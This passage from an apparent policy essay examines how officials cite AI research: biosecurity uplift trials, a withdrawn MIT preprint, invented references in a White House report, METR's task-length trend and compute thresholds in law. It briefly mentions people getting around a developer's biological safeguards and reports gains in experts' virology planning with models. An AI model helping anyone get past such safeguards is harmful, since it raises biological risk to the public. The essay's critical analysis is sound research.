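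Neither trial provides much evidence about people who already know biology. The main evidence about them comes from system cards, the documents in which developers report tests of their own models. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), biologists with doctorates did almost twice as well on a virology planning task with the model as with the internet alone. In trials of Claude Mythos Preview (2026) with 33 such biologists, the average score was 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it. The difference was statistically significant, although none of the plans was fully workable. OpenAI's 2024 trial had already provided tentative evidence that experts gain more than students.

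These are a developer's tests of its own product, and they measure written plans. They still clearly improve on Amodei's testimony, because a senator can now see the size of the comparison. They also show how quickly a null result can go out of date. NTIA wrote in 2024 that no current model offered uplift, and within two years a developer reported a significant gain in experts' written plans. An official who now quotes 5.2% and 6.6% as proof that chatbots are harmless would repeat Budd's mistake in the other direction. The trial tested novices with the models of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues' data support the conclusion that those models did not measurably raise the share of novices who finished the core tasks, probably helped a little with single steps, and might have helped more than such a small trial could detect.

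Congress doesn't get that sentence from its own researchers. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing updated on 16 November, attributes concerns to "some researchers", notes that an AI model may uplift a person's knowledge or skills, and names no uplift trial. It does include caveats when it mentions an Anthropic report about people who had got around the company's biological safeguards, adding that they were working scientists and that Anthropic did not claim they meant harm. But a staffer who read only the briefing would not learn that anyone had measured uplift, or that the results differ between novices and experts and between computer-based tests and laboratory work.

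The same briefing describes a policy that depends much less on the answer. On 5 November 2026 the White House required everyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who must check both the customer and the sequence. Soice and colleagues had recommended universal screening of DNA orders in 2023, along with tests of new models. An attacker who needs synthetic DNA must obtain it whether the instructions came from a chatbot or a textbook, so the case for screening does not depend on the MIT exercise.

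## Withdrawn and non-existent studies in official documents

The MIT classroom exercise on chatbots and viruses was weak evidence, but nobody doubts that it took place. Early in 2025, officials in North America and Europe cited another MIT paper, about AI in a company's laboratory. In May, the university announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data. That same month, the White House published a report on children's health whose references included studies that did not exist.

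### A laboratory with 1,018 scientists

Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at MIT, circulated the laboratory paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, in November 2024. It described a large American company that had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing new materials. The company had supposedly introduced the tool in three waves from May 2022 and randomly assigned teams to the waves, so that one could compare scientists who had the tool with those still waiting for it.

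According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, patent filings rose by 39%, and prototypes of products containing the new materials rose by 17%. It reported that output rose by 81% among the top tenth of scientists and hardly at all among the bottom third, because the best scientists could tell which of the tool's suggestions were worth testing. It also described a survey in which 82% of the scientists said they were less satisfied with their work.

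Economists had been arguing about whether AI would speed up research, which could matter more for long-run growth than faster office work, but they had little data. Toner-Rodgers offered "the first causal evidence of AI's impact on real-world R&D". The Economist and The Wall Street Journal cited the paper. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, two of MIT's leading economists praised it: Daron Acemoglu, who had just shared the Nobel prize in economics, and David Autor. Toner-Rodgers had thanked both for their guidance.

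The Wall Street Journal later reported that a computer scientist with experience in materials science had approached the two economists in January 2025 to ask how the technology worked and why he had not heard of a laboratory with such results. The economists took their concerns to the university, which conducted a confidential review in early February.

The public learned of it on 16 May. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT wrote that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion. MIT referred to "the effects of misconduct" but did not disclose the outcome of the review because of privacy law and its own policy. Outsiders therefore don't know which parts of the data, if any, were real.

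### Three citations in six weeks

Officials at three institutions cited the paper between the review in February and the statement in May. They could not have known that the university already doubted it.

Michael Barr, then vice chair for supervision at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, relied on the paper least. Barr (2025) set out two hypothetical futures in *Artificial Intelligence*, a speech given on 18 February. In the more dramatic one, AI transforms materials science through "programmable materials and self-healing substances". A footnote lists the paper among several works under the words "For more on material sciences innovation". Barr gave none of the paper's numbers, and its abstract mentions neither kind of material.

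The Congressional Research Service used the paper much more heavily, as the third of three case studies in a short briefing for Congress, *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work*, published on 27 March 2025. The analyst wrote that scientists "with early access to the GenAI tool discovered 44% more new materials" than colleagues who were still waiting for it. The briefing gave the setting, a single American company in 2022, and described the results accurately. It did not mention that Toner-Rodgers was a student or that the paper was an unreviewed preprint, and it gave no publication status for the other two studies either.

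Part of the briefing's argument also depended on the paper. In the other two studies, of software developers and customer service agents, AI helped less experienced workers most, whereas the paper reported that in the laboratory it helped people who were already productive. The analyst concluded from this disagreement that much was still unknown about which workers AI would affect most.

Five days later Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, made a stronger argument from the same contrast. In *The transformative power of AI*, Lagarde (2025) said that early studies had found the largest gains among lower-skilled workers, but that "newer studies" of complex tasks "tell a different story". She said that high performers had gained disproportionately in running a business, investing, and scientific research, for which the footnote names Toner-Rodgers. She inferred that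 AI was likely to increase inequality in the labour market.

Her inference may still be right, since two of the three studies remain. But both date from 2023, the same year as the "early" study in her footnotes. Without Toner-Rodgers there is no newer wave of research, and the remaining papers disagree but study different kinds of work.

### After the withdrawal

The Congressional Research Service corrected its briefing within days of MIT's statement. The new version bears the same date as the statement, though the file's electronic signature is from 20 May. The service removed the case study and added a note at the end that names the paper and quotes the advice not to rely on it. These briefings carry version numbers and the name of the analyst responsible, so the service had a routine for changing them and a person to do it.

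This correction was good but incomplete. In March the analyst had written that the findings "highlight how much is still unknown" about which workers AI will affect, because the studies disagreed. That sentence is still in the briefing, although the two remaining studies agree with each other. It is probably true, but it no longer follows from the evidence in the briefing. Removing a study means rechecking the conclusions that depended on it. The March version also remains in an independent archive of the service's reports.

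When last checked, the Federal Reserve's page had no correction (December 2025), and neither did the European Central Bank's (July 2026). A bank can reasonably leave the text of a speech unchanged, because it records what someone said on a particular day, but it could still add a note under the text or beside the footnote. Without one, a student who finds Lagarde's speech today will see no sign of a problem with the paper it cites.

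Six months after MIT's statement, UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, repeated the paper's findings in an issues paper for a meeting of the UN's science and technology commission on 17 November 2025. *Science, Technology and Innovation in the age of AI* (2025) reported that with AI "the output of top researchers nearly doubles" and that 82% of scientists were less satisfied with their jobs. It left out that the survey concerned a single company, so the 82% figure reads as if it described scientists in general.

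The issues paper was an unedited draft, and the passage appears under the heading "Preliminary findings". Still, arXiv had marked the preprint as withdrawn in May, so anyone who followed the link in the reference list that autumn would have seen this. According to UNCTAD, the UN's report for the commission's 2026 session builds on the issues paper, so mistakes in the draft could have carried over into a more formal document.

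UNCTAD's staff may have worked from notes taken before May, or from one of the many copies of the abstract. In January 2026, IDEAS, a large index of economics papers, still showed Toner-Rodgers's full abstract, including the 44% figure, with no notice of the withdrawal. The only sign of it was the phrase "revised May 2025", which most readers would take to mean that the paper had been improved.

MIT had trouble getting even the original preprint withdrawn. As it understood arXiv's rules, only an author can request a withdrawal. It told Toner-Rodgers to do so, and when he had not by 16 May, it wrote to arXiv itself. News outlets can run a second story, as The Decoder did when it reported MIT's statement and acknowledged its earlier coverage of the results. An official document usually has no second edition, and nobody notifies the people who cited a paper when it is withdrawn. Someone may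 also take the 44% figure from a briefing without opening the preprint.

MIT's statement removes one study from the evidence on whether AI helps materials scientists. The withdrawal does not show that AI fails to help them, and the question remains open.

### A spreadsheet and a debt threshold

Economists had already seen a famous paper spread further than its correction. *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, reported that advanced economies grew much more slowly once public debt exceeded 90% of yearly national output, with average growth of −0.1% a year above that level. The paper appeared while governments were deciding whether to cut spending after the financial crisis. In 2013 the US House Budget Committee, under Paul Ryan, described it as "conclusive empirical evidence" that debt above 90% harms growth.

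That same year Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried and failed to reproduce the result. Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their spreadsheet. Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin found that a formula had left out five countries and that the averages excluded some years of high debt and good growth. The method also counted every country equally, so one terrible year in New Zealand weighed as much as 19 years in Britain. By their calculation, growth averaged 2.2% when debt was above 90% of GDP. Growth was still lower at high debt than at moderate debt, but there was no longer a sharp drop at 90%. Reinhart and Rogoff accepted the spreadsheet error, defended their other choices and maintained that high debt goes with slower growth.

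This dispute was public, unlike MIT's review, and newspapers around the world covered it, but policymakers kept citing the paper. *The Risks Of Using Research-Based Evidence In Policymaking* (Social Science Space, 2023) reports that Kat Hart, an analyst at Overton, an index of policy documents, counted 320 citations of the paper in policy documents from 23 countries by December 2023. That total includes documents that could not have mentioned the critique because they were published before it.

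Hart explains how to look for the others by searching the database for the paper's DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign, and reading the passage around each citation. One can also check whether a document cites the 2013 critique. An International Monetary Fund report on low-carbon policy in the Middle East and Central Asia, for example, cites the original paper but none of the work against it.

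The second check is quick but crude. A document that cites only the original may be using a part that nobody disputes, and one that cites both may still get the dispute wrong, so somebody has to read the passages. Hart's own article calls the paper retracted, apparently by mistake, since Reinhart and Rogoff issued a list of corrections instead. Software that flags retracted papers would therefore not flag this one.

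The method works less well for the materials paper. Barr and the Congressional Research Service linked to a copy on the author's personal website, and Lagarde's footnote has no link or identifier, so a search by DOI would miss all three. No rebuttal has been published either. One would have to search for the title and then for a mention of MIT's statement.

### References to works that nobody wrote

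On 22 May 2025, six days after MIT's statement, the White House published an assessment of children's health by a commission under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. It had more than 500 references. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the cited works did not appear to exist. One was an article about adolescent anxiety that the commission had attributed to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes and others. Keyes told NOTUS that she had not written it.

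The White House press secretary blamed formatting, and the administration posted a corrected version. The health department said the substance had not changed. If a claim stays the same after its source turns out not to exist, the source was probably never the reason for the claim. This is an extreme form of Weiss's political use, since the cited research does not exist.

NOTUS also found real studies that the commission had misdescribed. Mariana Figueiro, who studies light and sleep, said the commission had presented her team's work as research on children, although the participants were college students. Greenberg's term for this is citation diversion. A misdescribed study is harder to detect than an invented title because the reference leads to a real article by the right person.

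The Washington Post found traces of OpenAI's software in some of the report's web links. Language models can easily produce false references because they generate text that resembles the references in their training data. A false reference may name a real researcher and a real journal but give a plausible title for an article that doesn't exist.

References to non-existent works have also appeared in South Africa's draft national AI policy and in publications of ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Probably nobody was assigned to look up the references. Unfamiliarity with AI is a less likely explanation, because the staff responsible work on digital technology.

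An invented reference does not by itself prove that someone used a chatbot. Long before ChatGPT, a publisher's instructions for authors included a made-up article, *The art of writing a scientific article*, to show how to format a reference. The management scholar Anne-Wil Harzing found nearly 400 papers that cited it as if it were real, mostly because authors left the example in by accident. AI makes such errors more common and much more convincing.

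### Matching the check to the failure

Suspected fraud, an uncorrected record and an unchecked reference list can all lead to false statements in official documents, but they need different safeguards. Opening every reference before publication would have exposed the invented works and UNCTAD's use of the withdrawn preprint. At five minutes each, 500 references would take one person about a week. This check would not have helped the Congressional Research Service in March 2025, because the paper was then online without a warning and contained the results that the analyst reported.

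Peer review might not have helped either. Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper to *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, but referees mostly judge the methods and reasoning, and trust that the data exist. Members of Congress who saw a label such as "unreviewed preprint" would have had reason to be careful, but they would not have known what was wrong. Preprints are also so common in this field that readers may stop noticing the label.

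To detect fabricated data, someone other than the author has to see the data or contact the organisation said to have supplied them. Herndon could find the spreadsheet error because he had the spreadsheet. The materials paper had one author and did not name the company, so an official could have asked who else had confirmed that the experiment took place. A materials scientist would also have been a better first reader than another economist, because the early doubts were about the technology and the laboratory rather than the statistics.

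None of these checks helps when a document was accurate at publication but problems with a source emerge later. Someone has to recheck the main sources after publication to find those. An institution can't do this for every footnote, but it could for the few studies its argument depends on. By that standard, Barr's footnote could wait, but Lagarde's remark about newer studies should have had a note beneath it by the summer of 2025.

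## The graph of AI task length and what officials read into it

The materials paper failed because nobody could vouch for its data, but officials can wrongly summarise even a well-documented study that later work has broadly confirmed. In January 2026 the White House's economists wrote that the length of tasks AI can complete had been doubling every seven months for six years. They took this from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what AI models can do.

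The result first appeared in METR's blog post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* on 19 March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave the full account in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Only the paper's title includes the word "software".

### From a stopwatch to a trend

Most tests of AI models give a percentage score that can't be compared with scores on other tests. Kwa and colleagues wanted a single scale for the weak models of 2019 and the strong ones of 2025, so they used the time tasks take people. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, took people a few seconds. One task of about an hour was to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and one eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading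 strategies run 30 times faster.

Skilled people did the tasks first. Those who did the longer tasks were mostly contractors with about five years' experience on average, and METR paid them bonuses for succeeding and for working quickly. The researchers averaged the times of the successful attempts, using the geometric mean so that one very slow person would not distort the result. They estimated the times themselves for 21 tasks that had no usable human times.

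Next, the researchers ran each AI model about eight times on every task, with software that let it type commands and see the results. They counted each attempt as a success or a failure. For each model they then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The *time horizon*, h, is the task length, measured in skilled-human working time, at which the model has a 50% chance of success, because the exponent is zero when t equals h.

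Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length. A 15-minute task is two doublings below the horizon, so the model succeeds about 77% of the time. A four-hour task is two doublings above it, and success falls to 23%. The model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real data, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

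Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over the whole period the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). They added that the trend might have sped up since 2024. If the trend continued and held for real work, AI would succeed at month-long software tasks half the time by about mid-2029.

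Doubling a model's horizon does not make the model twice as good. If the model in the example went from one hour to two, its success rate would rise from 23% to 35% on four-hour tasks and from 77% to 86% on 15-minute tasks. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) nevertheless described AI as "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months.

### Two White House reports

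The White House Council of Economic Advisers wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) that the length of tasks AI can successfully complete was "doubling every 7 months for the past 6 years". The council was listing measures that officials should watch, including investment, prices and the growth of training computation. The sentence has no success rate, no mention of software and no margin of error.

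The chart beneath the text is better because its title specifies software engineering tasks and a 50% success rate, which gives a careful reader two of the three qualifications. Neither the text nor the notes to the chart mentions uncertainty. METR's confidence interval for the newest model on the chart, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, extended beyond 20 hours, but the vertical axis ends at six hours, so the interval would not have fit.

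The doubling time was also out of date. The council's chart includes models from late 2025, but its text relies on the post from March. That same January, one of the study's main authors wrote, in a note that METR published, that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, which means they doubled roughly every three and a half months, twice as fast as the White House figure. The council therefore understated the recent speed of progress, although losing caveats usually makes a finding sound more dramatic. It also overstated how widely and reliably the finding applied.

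In the same passage, the council also cited the March post to say that the best current AI agents (models set up to take actions as well as answer questions) could not carry out substantive projects by themselves or fully replace a remote executive assistant. That may still have been true in January 2026, but a ten-month-old post could not establish it, because the horizon had grown so much since.

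The council also inferred that AI was becoming able to manage ever larger projects "on its own". The models worked on METR's tasks without help, but those tasks were self-contained. Unlike most projects at work, none required coordinating with colleagues or knowing a project's history.

All three of the council's footnotes on the subject link to the blog post. By then Kwa and colleagues had presented the paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so a peer-reviewed version with the confidence interval was available. The links end in a tracking code of the kind that marketing software adds to emails, so whoever wrote the footnotes had probably clicked through from a newsletter.

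The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the 2026 Economic Report of the President, repeats the passage almost word for word. It improves the sentence about doubling by referring readers to the chart, which has a more careful title, but it keeps the seven-month figure. Both reports take that figure from the same blog post, so an official who finds it in both does not have two independent sources.

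Little in either report depends on the exact number. The council wanted to show that AI was changing fast, which is true whether the doubling time is seven months or three and a half. But an accurate version would have been only slightly longer: the length of software tasks that AI completes half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and has grown faster since. An official planning how often to review a rule on AI would need that version, because a task length that doubles every three and a half months grows more than tenfold in a year, while one that doubles every seven months grows a little over threefold.

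### A witness and 16 programmers

Five months after the council's report, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reviewed the research on AI and work for the Senate Banking Committee. His review, *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026), cited a different METR study and did not mention time horizons. In that study, a randomised trial, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with AI, though they believed it had cut their working time by 20%.

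Rinehart reported the number of programmers and described the study as "much more limited" than the others he had discussed, which is more care than many witnesses take. He gave the paper's year but did not mention that the trial tested AI tools from early 2025, which a senator could learn only from the paper's title in a footnote. He concluded that the work "makes clear that AI has real limits", especially for highly skilled people. But a trial of 16 programmers using tools more than a year old could not show how the tools of June 2026 affected highly skilled people.

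The two METR studies are compatible because one measures what a model can do alone on an isolated task, and the other measures whether AI makes programmers faster on code they already know well. A senator who had heard only about the graph would probably expect programmers to be much faster with AI, and one who had read only Rinehart's testimony might not know how quickly the models were improving.

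### Tidy tasks and unfamiliar code

Critics most often object that METR's tasks are unlike real work, and Kwa and colleagues made much of this argument themselves. A program must be able to score the result, which rules out most tasks that need judgement. The models don't have to deal with other people or other AI systems, conditions rarely change while they work, and a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt.

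*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) adds that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for success, works best on automatically scored tasks. Developers can therefore train models most easily on tasks much like METR's. Human time is also an imperfect guide to what AI finds difficult. Models fail at some spatial reasoning problems that people solve in moments, and they quickly finish other tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

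Kwa and colleagues tested part of the objection. They scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a scarce resource. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. This is fairly good evidence for the trend, but it also suggests that any single horizon should not be taken literally. Even METR's messiest tasks were tidier than much office work.

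The choice of human testers matters at least as much. METR gave its contractors a handful of real programming problems from its own code, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained that code. In one case, a staff member needed five minutes and a contractor needed 81. The AI models' success rates matched what the contractors' times predicted and were worse than what the staff's times predicted. Judging by this tiny sample, a "one-hour task" on METR's scale might take someone who knows the code between 3 and 12 minutes. An employer who hears "one hour" will probably think of an employee's time rather than an outside contractor's.

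Another of METR's choices, leaving out failed human attempts when it calculated how long each task takes, probably makes the models look weaker than they are. On the two suites of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. Some people may have failed because the task needed more time than they gave it. If so, METR's figure for that task is too short and the models' horizons are too low. METR's pay scheme encouraged people to give up early, because contractors could earn more by leaving a hard task and starting another.

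Statisticians have also questioned whether equal multiples of human time are equal increases in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rose steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore far easier for a model than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A reader who sees a straight line on METR's usual chart, where each step up the axis multiplies the time by the same factor, may assume that the models made equal progress at every stage.

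### METR's list of misreadings

The graph had by then spread well beyond specialists. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who thought it had introduced many people to the argument that AI would matter a great deal. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, recommends the graph to busy policymakers and calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. Fox also prints the 80% version. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), optimists have used the graph to argue that machines with general human abilities are close, and company heads have changed strategy because of it. The graph does not measure general ability or how many jobs AI could replace.

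Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, who co-wrote the study, as saying that people were "reading too much into the graph". METR's January note lists the misreadings at length. AI usually finishes tasks much faster than a person, so a five-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for five hours. It also does not mean that people can hand over every task shorter than five hours. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR has too few tasks to measure horizons at a 99% success rate.

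METR's best estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note's author wrote that they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Ranking two models whose horizons differ by 20%, as news reports on a new release tend to do, therefore makes little sense.

Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. A follow-up study using the same method found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks where a model must operate a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. This variation is the weakest point of the White House sentence, which refers to "tasks" in general. An office worker who mostly clicks through forms would have learned almost nothing from the software figure about how well AI could do the same job.

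The author still defended the slope of the long-run trend, which the study was designed to measure. A factor of two matters a great deal to an estimate of what a particular model can do today, but much less to the slope, because the horizons on the graph range from seconds to hours.

### Faster growth and a worn-out test

Within months of the White House report, METR's tasks were almost too short to measure the models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less. In March, Ajeya Cotra of METR reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She did not take the estimate literally, because there were few very long tasks and the human times for many of them were guesses. But in January she had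 expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, and after seven weeks that already looked too low.

METR then built harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the best horizon had been about an hour. At a doubling every seven months, it would have reached only about seven hours by November 2026. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed, but that change does not easily explain so wide a gap. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found a speed-up in several other measures of AI progress, beginning around 2024, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check.

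METR's November tests support that warning. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the article gives the original doubling time as four months, when Kwa and colleagues had found seven, so a reader would conclude that progress had barely sped up.

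An outside check supports the slope of the trend more than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which might also affect the doubling time.

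The length of tasks AI can complete has therefore kept growing, and on checkable software tasks it grew faster than the White House reported. It is much less clear whether it is growing at anything like that pace for ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

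Ramez Naam derived those estimates from scores on a separate index of AI capability, so they are not METR's own measurements. METR's results on messy tasks would also suggest shorter horizons on real work. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts, which is a bigger problem for anyone extrapolating the graph. Four months at one company is limited evidence, but it comes from the kind of work that the White House's economists were trying to describe.

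## Training computation: a research trend written into law

METR's trend reached officials as a sentence in a report, but governments turned an older trend into legal limits. The older trend relates the quality of a language model to the amount of arithmetic its developer uses to train it. The research behind the limits did not measure danger. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model. The European Union chose 10^25 operations, and the US federal government, California and New York chose 10^26, ten times as many.

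### What the scaling studies measured

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model's prediction error, or loss, is low when it gave a high probability to the token that came next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured how loss changed with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and the amount of text and computation. One co-author was Dario Amodei, whose Senate testimony later relied on the growth of computing.

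The error fell along smooth curves called power laws. Doubling the number of parameters cut the error by about 5%, as long as the model had enough data. A tenfold increase in computation, used as efficiently as possible, cut it by about 11%. Before paying to train a large model, a developer could therefore estimate how well it would predict text.

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, not how useful it would be to a criminal. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They also wrote that they had no solid theoretical explanation for the trend and that it would eventually have to level off. Their largest models had about 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the models legislators later had in mind.

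Part of their advice soon changed. They had recommended that a developer with ten times the computation make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. They then trained Chinchilla with the same computation as an earlier model, Gopher, about 5.8 × 10^23 operations. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times as much training text, and it did better on a wide range of tests. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, questioned the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues had reported.

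Chinchilla was clearly more capable than Gopher, although it had fewer parameters and was trained with about the same amount of computation. A compute threshold would have missed this difference and ranked the two models equally, but it would still have been more accurate than a parameter threshold, which would have ranked Gopher higher.

### Counting the operations

Both studies used a simple estimate of training computation:

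C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more per parameter.

Two examples, close to the sizes of models that Meta released in 2024, show where the limits fall. For 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

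C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

For 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The smaller model falls below both limits, though it would cross the European one if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens. The larger model is at nearly four times the European limit but 38% of the American one. A company could therefore have to notify the European Commission and provide risk assessments for a model that the American limits didn't cover.

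### Where the figures came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to report their security measures and safety test results. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order gave no reason for either figure. The general threshold was evidently meant for future models, since no developer had officially reported reaching it by July 2024 (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). The order also directed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them "as needed on a regular basis". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

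The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing, and that reaching it cost an estimated tens of millions of euros. That is a good reason to set a threshold near the leading models of the day, but it is not evidence that models become dangerous at that point. Heim and Koessler put the cost lower, at about $7 million, but they assumed cheap rented chips and counted only the final training run.

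The act also has more ways to correct the figure than the American laws do. The European Commission can change it or add other thresholds through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. It can also designate a model below the limit as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as the model's capabilities or number of users. A developer whose model is above the limit can argue that the model does not pose such a risk.

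The Commission will probably need to use these powers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10^26. A threshold that covers 165 models no longer singles out the most advanced ones, which is a reason to raise it. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a model at any given level of danger will need fewer operations each year, which is a reason to lower it. The choice depends on whether the law is meant to cover the leading companies' models or any model above a fixed level of danger.

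California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill with the same threshold in 2024, partly because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He then commissioned an expert report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". Under SB 53, the state's technology department must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can adopt them.

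New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. Changing either figure would require new legislation. Later amendments brought the act, which takes effect in January 2027, closer to California's law.

Neither state's law explains why the figure is 10^26. The states probably took it from the federal order, which gave no reason for it. This is much like a citation chain, except that it doesn't lead back to an original study. An official who sees the same number in three American documents could take it for independent agreement among experts.

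### Hooker's objections

In the best-known critique, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that a government could justify a particular number only if it knew how risks change as computation grows, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting this.

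The American limit for biological models is her best example. When she wrote, one model had already exceeded it sixfold and several others were close, yet none seemed to pose a very different risk from earlier models. A developer could also avoid the limit by keeping biological data below half of the training data.

Hooker also pointed out that small models were overtaking much larger ones. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39% to 77% in about two years. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 easily beat Falcon, which had 180 billion.

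This evidence is weaker than it looks because Hooker sorted the models by parameters, while the laws count training operations. Meta trained the small Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out at 7.2 × 10^23 operations, more than it took to train Gopher, which has 35 times as many parameters. Small models improved partly because developers used far more computation to train them, but that doesn't explain all of the improvement. Falcon's developers used about five times as much computation as Meta did for the small Llama 3, but produced a worse model.

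She proposed a threshold that would adjust automatically to cover a fixed percentile of each year's models, combined with an index of several risk measures. That would keep the number of regulated models manageable. But a fixed percentile covers the same share of models whether all of that year's models are harmless or most are dangerous, so regulators would have to rely mostly on the index to judge risk.

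Hooker led a research laboratory at Cohere, which develops language models and has an interest in how governments regulate them. Cohere's briefing for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*, draws on her essay. As with Peppin and colleagues' work on biological risk, readers should know about the affiliation.

### A cheap first filter

Heim and Koessler defended thresholds while conceding much of this. They argued that computation correlates with prediction error, prediction error with ability, and ability with risk. Because none of these correlations is perfect, they called computation "a very crude proxy for risk".

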